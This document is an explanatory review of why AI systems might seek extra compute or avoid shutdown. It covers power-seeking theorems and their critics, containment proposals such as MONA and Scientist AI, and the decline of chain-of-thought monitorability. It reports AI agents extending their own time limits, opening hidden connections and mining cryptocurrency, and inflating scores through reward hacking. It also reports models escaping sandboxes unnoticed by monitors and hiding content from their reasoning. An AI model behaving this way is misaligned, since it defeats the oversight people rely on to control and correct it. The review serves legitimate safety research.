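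None of these steps depends on what the question is about. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine asked only for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computers to find one.

Bostrom grants that a system with access to reliable experts may not need much intelligence of its own. But he doesn't think a modest goal is enough to stop a system from acquiring more resources. Suppose a system only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is less useful than the last, but if checking has no downside for the system and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring resources for further checks.

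### What extra compute is worth

The earlier worked example can be extended to measure this pressure. In that example, a program chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an option that gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. It can simulate the second option, but each simulation subtracts 0.01 from its total. In the extended version, the program can also accept a single deduction at the start to move to hardware on which simulations subtract nothing.

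Perfect knowledge of the probability would raise the expected payoff to 0.625, which is 0.125 more than the program would earn without simulating. But the program can already simulate, and its best policy earns 0.577 without the new hardware, so hardware that provided perfect knowledge would be worth only 0.048. Hardware that only halved the penalty for each simulation would raise the payoff to 0.592, so it would be worth about 0.015.

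These values can change as the program works. After one success and one failure, the two options are tied again, and free simulations are worth 0.053. So the pressure grows slightly when early results are inconclusive. This fits Tallinn's suspicion that a tool's internal workings would start to matter on hard questions.

Next, multiply both options' payoffs by a thousand and leave the penalty at 0.01. The ceiling rises to 125. But simulations now cost almost nothing compared with what is at stake, so the program can already afford plenty of them. If it always runs an odd number *n* of simulations, its expected payoff is:

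625 − 125/(*n* + 2) − 0.01*n*

With *n* = 109 this is 622.8, so free simulations could add at most 2.2.

| Stakes | Without the new hardware | Expected payoff without it | Most it should pay at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No simulations possible | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Original | 0.01 per simulation | 0.577 | 0.048 |
| A thousand times higher | No simulations possible | 500 | 125 |
| A thousand times higher | 0.01 per simulation | At least 622.8 | 2.2 or less |

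High stakes therefore create a strong pressure to get *some* computing power, but a much weaker pressure to get more. This result depends on how quickly simulations stop being useful, and here more of them add little after about a hundred. The pressure could last much longer in a search for a difficult proof, which may produce nothing until it has used an enormous amount of computation.

The pressure to avoid interruption depends heavily on how the designers score unfinished work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone switches the program off before it answers, and that a missing answer scores zero. Preventing this is worth a tenth of the whole payoff, or 0.058 with the original stakes and about 62 with the higher ones. With the higher stakes, that is nearly thirty times the value of free simulations. If an interrupted program instead gets credit for whichever option looked best at the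 time, the value of preventing interruption falls from 62 to at most 12.

If simulations carry no penalty from the start, the program keeps running them and never answers, because another simulation might help and can't hurt. Hay and colleagues proved a bound that rules this out for any fixed positive penalty.

### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that the program itself pays for its computation. If it can take over an idle server while somebody else pays the electricity bill, using the server costs the program nothing, so it should take the server even if the gain is only 0.0001. To restrain a program, a penalty on computation must cover all the computation the program can get, including computation that other people pay for.

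The calculation also assumes that the program can choose to make the purchase. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that this makes no sense for real algorithms, because a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it, and no amount of computing power would lead it to pursue that goal outside that space. The objection is good for A\*, query planners and SATzilla, since engineers listed everything those systems can do. It is much weaker for a recursive language model, because starting another process and opening a document are both commands it can issue.

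A third assumption is that the system can tell that more computing would help. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on LessWrong, points out that a system won't see acquiring computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it can achieve more with more computing resources.

The Sokoban network that walked in circles suggests that a system can gain computing time with less understanding than this. Its training included nothing about processors, yet it in effect accepted the usual penalty for each extra move in exchange for more time to compute. It could gain only as much as its small grid allowed.

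### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that seeking power is useful for most goals. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

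Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count, and *V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, while a state where it can either stay or move permanently to another has a power of 2/3.

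The shutdown result comes from counting reward assignments. Suppose shutting down leads to one final state, and staying on lets the agent settle in any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states, and the shutdown state gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for a wide range of environments.

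They prove it for *optimal* policies, in finite environments where the agent can see everything relevant. They only conjecture that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli extend the results to agents that aren't optimal, including some that learn from experience. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar also argue formally that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. But the paper leaves open whether today's most capable models represent shutdown as undesirable at all. It also notes that Turner himself has warned against assuming that trained systems try to maximize their reward.

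The original theorems also support the claim about compute much less well than the claim about interruption. An optimal policy already takes the best action in every state, so it would gain nothing from running a simulation. More computing power is valuable only to a system that still has to work out what to do. The model could include processors as objects that open up more final states, but the theorem would then treat them like any other useful object.

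### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often conflate three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

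He also reverses the theorem's prediction by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and there are three elsewhere, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 of every 13 arrangements of rewards, so the same counting argument now predicts that most agents will go there. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

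Thorstad's other main objection is that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about the agent itself. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most rearrangements of that person's values would favor one of the crimes. This doesn't mean the woman was lucky to be unharmed, because upbringing doesn't assign a person's values at random, just as training doesn't assign an AI's values at random.

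This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. It weakens the argument about compute less, because that argument doesn't need random rewards and starts from a goal developers do train for, a good answer. Thorstad's point about the bank still applies, since a model trained to give good answers may also have learned not to break into servers. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research, and he offers its refusal as evidence that language models understand such limits. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how a model will behave during a long task. In Epoch AI's research test, for example, some models knowingly inflated their scores.

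In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent whose desires are random. He finds that such an agent is biased toward choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires. But he concludes that we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent will promote its own survival, improve its own intelligence or acquire resources. His result shows how much the argument depends on specific assumptions about goals and options. The calculation above still applies to an agent that wants one particular answer and can buy the means to find it.

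*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence, but suggests that the idea predicts behavior better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A model deciding whether to start one more process is very far from having that chance. Its choice depends on ordinary details such as the price, the likely benefit and what its instructions allow.

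### Drexler's condition

Eric Drexler raises a different objection in *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026). He accepts that the convergence argument holds under its own conditions, but one of them is that a system *acts* on final goals and doesn't merely reason about them. A model asked for a plan to take over a data center could write an excellent one without carrying out any of it.

Drexler doesn't expect training to produce final goals of this kind by default. Developers adjust a model's parameters to improve its performance on tasks, and they don't measure the model's survival. He remarks that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or to play at all. Omohundro's robot, by contrast, had the goal of winning as many games as possible. If its goal were only to find the best move in the current position, it would have no reason to avoid being unplugged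 once it had moved.

Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text written by people who want to survive and gain power, and may reproduce that behavior in some contexts. Reinforcement learning or a careless deployment could also produce it. He thinks engineers can deal with these risks through training, design and oversight. He also argues that his side has less to prove, because it only has to show that *some* designs keep very capable systems within bounds.

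A system that manages its own search meets part of Drexler's condition, because it chooses each computation to serve a goal, though that goal may be only to answer the current question. The program in the worked example had a goal that covered a single choice and did not include surviving afterward, yet it still had reason to obtain faster simulations. So even a short-lived goal can create some pressure to acquire compute. Without a lasting goal, however, the system has no reason to keep the extra processors after it answers, or to collect them for questions that nobody has asked yet. Drexler's condition is therefore a good reply to Omohundro's most alarming predictions, but it only partly answers the basic argument.

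### Incidents so far

The most quoted example of a system seeking more time is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024. It used existing language models to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and draft a paper. Its developers reported that when some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited a script to launch itself repeatedly.

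The second was almost certainly just a mistake, since endless copies of a script don't finish an experiment. The first fits the instrumental argument better, because more time would have helped, but the model didn't need a general goal of gaining time to do it. A program had stopped with a timeout error, and raising the limit is one of the first things many programmers would try. The model may have read its task literally, as getting the code to run to the end, and treated the limit as another setting. A faulty reward is a less likely explanation, because the developers didn't train the underlying models for this work.

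A more worrying case is ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, the cloud provider's firewall detected suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team traced it to the agent, which had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The team's training report, published in December 2025, describes both as instrumental side effects of training an agent to use tools.

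The mining is odd evidence that the agent had a goal of gaining compute, because it took processors away from the agent's training. It would fit Omohundro's argument, in which the robot also wants money, if the agent had then spent the proceeds on computing for its tasks. A faulty reward could explain the behavior if attempts that included mining or the hidden connection tended to score better. The agent might also have been imitating its training data, where instructions for mining on other people's servers are easy to find. The team would have to compare the rewards of attempts with and without the behavior to support the report's own explanation.

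OpenAI's o1 escaping its test environment is a clearer case of instrumental behavior, since the test was broken and the model needed wider access to complete it. But it gained access rather than computing power, and it used that access for its assigned task.

A faulty reward best explains the repeated training runs in Epoch's test, because the scoring gave credit for lucky results. As long as each repeat had some chance of raising the score, more compute was useful to the models even though it added nothing to the research. A badly designed score can therefore encourage models to seek more compute than an honest attempt at the task would need. Something similar may have happened when R1-Zero's responses grew longer in training.

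An experiment could separate these explanations because they predict different behavior. Researchers could give a model a hard task and leave extra processors within reach, then vary whether the processors would help. If the model took them even when they were useless, habit or error would be the likely cause. The researchers could also tell the model that the limit on computing is deliberate. A model that had misread its task should then stop, while one that had learned to put its score first might continue, but only when the extra computing would raise the score. Repeating the experiment with a score that gave no credit for lucky runs would show how much of the behavior came from the reward.

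## Whether bounded or short-sighted internal search can stay safe

A system has a reason to take extra processors only if taking them is among its options and its goal makes them worth having. Several researchers accept that capable systems will manage their own search, and try to keep that search harmless by limiting the systems' options or goals.

People use words like "bounded" and "myopic" for three different limits. A *resource cap* restricts how much a system may compute, as in Karnofsky's plan to stop self-improvement after a set number of rounds. A *one-step stopping rule* restricts how far ahead a system looks when deciding whether to compute further. A *short-sighted objective* restricts which consequences count, giving no value to anything after the current answer or episode.

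A system can have any of these limits without the others. A program that designs dams could follow the one-step rule and stop after a minute, yet score each design on how it holds up for a century. A program with a short-sighted objective could compute for a month before giving its one answer.

The earlier example, in which a program pays 0.01 for each simulation of an uncertain option, shows how differently the limits affect the pressure to acquire compute:

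| Limit | Most the program should pay for free simulations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.048 |
| Cap of three simulations | 0.023 |
| One-step stopping rule | 0.010 |
| Short-sighted objective | 0.048 |

The cap halves the pressure because the program can use only three free simulations. But once simulations are free, removing the cap would be worth 0.025, the rest of the original 0.048. A cap therefore works only if the program can't change it. The one-step program counts only what it would save on its next simulation, so it undervalues the hardware for the same reason it stops too early. The short-sighted objective makes no difference because the program's goal already covered only a single choice.

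### Bounded tasks and structured agency

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed that people could get what they want from advanced AI through a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task. No single agent would have to pursue a goal across all of them. *The Resource Frame* calls his more recent version a "structured agency architecture". In it, AI models draft competing plans and criticize them, and people choose one with AI advice. Specialized systems then carry out the tasks, and others assess the results so people can revise the plan. Drexler would limit each system's authority and resources but not its intelligence, and he expects smarter systems to do better in every role.

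Drexler claims that bounded tasks don't create the instrumental pressures that Omohundro and Bostrom described. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* points out that finishing an assignment on time and within budget means using fewer resources, not more. This depends on the budget covering everything the system can use. Otherwise the system could use whatever the budget leaves out to keep checking its work, like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking whether it has made 32 paperclips.

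Drexler's main evidence is that human organizations already work this way. People have sent spacecraft to the Moon although nobody understood the whole project. He also notes that developers increasingly build products from several models. This is decent evidence that the arrangement can handle large projects, but weaker evidence about systems far more capable than the people choosing among their plans. Those people would still depend on summaries, as Armstrong warned. Human decisions also take time, and Gwern expects anyone who waits for them to fall behind competitors.

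A process can also use unbounded computation even when each of its parts is bounded. Suppose each call in a recursive language model may use 10,000 tokens and start three more calls. By the tenth level below the first, the process can have made 88,573 calls and used nearly 900 million tokens without any call exceeding its budget. Output limits in commercial products have the same weakness, which a shared budget for the whole process would fix.

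Bounded goals can add up to an unbounded one in the same way. If Gwern is right about Google Maps, each of the company's A/B tests is a small task with an end date. But a company that always keeps the winning version and then starts another test is pursuing usage without limit.

Drexler's reply is about preventing collusion. He would give the parts opposing roles, such as competitor, critic and monitor, train them differently, and restrict their communication, so that they would be unlikely to cooperate toward an improper goal. This is a good answer to collusion, but a series of A/B tests can go wrong without it. Drexler partly accepts this. He worries about systems that developers select for pleasing people, gives social media algorithms as an example, and acknowledges that structured agency doesn't address some failures.

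### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to make a single powerful agent safe by combining a short-sighted objective with physical isolation. In their design, called boxed myopic AI, a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer, exchanges text with the agent, and rewards useful responses. The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current episode only, and opening the door ends the episode.

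A short-sighted agent in an ordinary office could still gain from outside help, for example by getting someone to connect more processors before the episode ended. In the sealed room, nothing that happens outside can affect the reward in time, so power over the outside world is useless to the agent, however intelligent it is.

The agent has to learn how its reward works, though, and it might get this wrong. A model in which later events outside the room affect the reward could fit the agent's experience as well as the true model does. Cohen and his co-authors therefore treat models that need more memory as less probable, and assume that simulating those outside events takes extra memory. Given this and other assumptions, they prove that the agent eventually sees no benefit in gaining power outside the room. They also prove it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who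 sometimes takes over so that the agent can learn from unfamiliar actions.

The guarantees apply only in the long run, and the idealized design needs far too much computation to implement as written. The agent still has a reason to manipulate the operator into giving high rewards, and the operator may act on its advice after leaving. Isolation also rules out the web searches and experiments that make current systems more useful.

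### Replacing later rewards with approval

Google DeepMind researchers have tested a method that needs no sealed room. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action for its immediate reward plus the rewards it leads to later. MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment:

- Ordinary training maximizes immediate reward + expected later rewards.
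- MONA maximizes immediate reward + approval.

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. The overseer can be a person or another model. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that look useful to the overseer.

MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. MONA doesn't require anyone to notice it, because a later payoff never strengthens the step that prepared it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control those too. So training would give a MONA agent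 no reason to take over a server for use ten steps later, unless the overseer approved of doing so.

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that earned reward for passing them. Correct tests earned reward even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower in training but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back. The pattern held over ten training runs of each method. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the model was already good at such problems and the researchers had to prompt it to start out as a bad programmer.

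In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The models trained with ordinary training and with MONA both avoided the penalty almost entirely. But the model with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, and did much worse when the researchers changed only that detail. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality, and changing that detail made no difference to it.

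Pressure from the monitor doesn't seem to explain the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned points, and the model with ordinary training still didn't mention it. They think the model tended not to mention it even before training.

The third experiment took place on a small grid, where pushing a box into a hole earns 1 and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera first can score with two boxes. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the cheating route takes 30, their totals are 0.90 and 1.70, so ordinary training favors cheating. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets a reward of −0.01 and no approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried versions between MONA and ordinary training, and the agent became more likely to cheat as training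 counted rewards from further in the future. Even when they made the approval very inaccurate, some intermediate version still performed well without cheating.

Approval has to stay independent of results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model made from the rewritten application. The model in training learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model, and the cheating returned.

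An overseer can also correct the main weakness of a one-step stopping rule, which is that it may stop too early. In the simulation example, an overseer who realizes that a third simulation could follow can approve the second. This works only if the overseer understands what the computation is for.

MONA limits the agent because it won't learn good plans that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think a MONA agent could still outperform humans, but they expect it to earn less reward than an ordinary agent almost by definition, and they don't recommend the method for current systems.

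MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that returns the expected test results. Developers would have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge. Approving every paragraph of a long proof would be slow, but if a whole research session counted as one step, the overseer would not see most of what needs checking.

### When short-sighted training produces a far-sighted system

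A short-sighted training objective doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system. For example, the policy network of the chess engine Leela was trained only to choose the current move, but it learned to look ahead.

Looking ahead like this is harmless in itself, but it becomes dangerous if the system learns to prefer certain later outcomes. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility for learned optimizers in general, since a goal that extends beyond the episode may produce the same behavior in training as one that doesn't. A model might also learn such preferences from the human writing in its training data.

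Farquhar and colleagues accept the objection, noting that a model might have a "character" that leads it to pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning didn't encourage. They claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise add. The experiments support that claim, but they don't show how a MONA model would behave in an unfamiliar situation where a far-sighted goal and a short-sighted one would lead to different actions.

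### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues including Michael Cohen proposed removing goals altogether in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)

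Suppose a city asks whether closing a bridge will delay drivers by more than ten minutes. One theory of the traffic has a probability of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance of such a delay. The other has a probability of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The answer is then a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

The safety claim is that the question and the data determine the right probability, so the system cannot choose an answer because of the effects it would have. More computation should bring its estimate closer to that probability instead of giving it more ways to pursue a goal. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, but the case for the idea is still mainly theoretical.

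Tallinn's question about P and NP applies here too, because no computer can consider every theory and some process has to select which ones to examine. Bengio and his colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the correct probabilities directly. That avoids a separate planner with its own goal, but the network could still learn an internal search that nobody intended. The guarantee for a perfect approximation also may not hold for an imperfect one.

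A question can also lack a single right answer when people act on the answer. For example, a forecast for the back street between the two bridges depends on how many drivers follow it, so the designers would have to include an assumption about that number in the question. A user could also turn the system into part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some goal and then carrying it out.

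In case some developers keep building agents, Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This partly answers the worry that non-agentic systems will lose to agents, since a company could sell the two together. The guardrail would still have to be fast and accurate enough that companies didn't switch it off.

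### Competition and inspection

A short-sighted system is most likely to lose to a far-sighted one when results are easy to measure, as in Go or formal mathematics. MONA's disadvantage may disappear when the score is a poor measure of what people want. In the programming experiment, the MONA model scored lower but wrote better programs. Customers who noticed would prefer it, and Premise 4 would then favor the short-sighted system, but customers may see only the score.

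Another objection is that restrictions may hide a dangerous search without removing it. This objection comes from Bostrom's preference for building an agent openly, so that programmers can see its criteria. His preference made sense for systems whose criteria somebody writes down. In a modern language model, training produces the criteria, and calling the model an agent doesn't make them easier to read. Developers of both tools and agents therefore need some way to find out what a system is computing.

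Some limits on internal search are easier to check than others. An operator can enforce a resource cap by counting processor time, without understanding what the system computes. A stopping rule is also fairly easy to check if a separate program applies it, as in Re-FORC. But an operator can't directly measure whether a model's objective is short-sighted, and has to infer it from the model's behavior and any visible reasoning.

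### Reasoning that nobody can read

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For reasoning models, much of the useful evidence is the *chain of thought*, the text they write while working on a problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this text as a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it might be fragile.

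At first, the evidence was fairly encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that reading their reasoning worked substantially better than looking only at their actions and answers. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had trouble controlling what they wrote in their reasoning.

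By the end of 2026, the trend had reversed. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight might change. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in new models, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of them are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

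The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times measure the difficulty of the problems, not how long the models took. A cap on written reasoning would restrict Astra much less than its predecessors.

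AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, the test doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI was testing a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards turned off.

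Tests may be becoming less informative. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. A model that behaves well under these conditions might have a short-sighted objective, or it might behave well only because it recognized the test.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at solving problems without writing out the steps, and some changes in network design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models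 could increase control over written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

This makes the trend hard to avoid, because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks all leading companies to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. draganover also mentions reports that Astra is a looped model, like Ouro, which would let it do more computation without writing more text.

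Developers can use training to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The stage doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that hadn't been altered in this way.

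Another option is to use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. OpenAI found in 2025 that this could match a larger model reasoning at low effort and be easier to monitor, but required more computing. A company that chose this option would pay more for reasoning that people can check, while its competitors could spend the same money on better answers. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. He also co-authored the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how monitorable their models are, and the European Union's code of practice now provides for such reports to the EU's AI Office.
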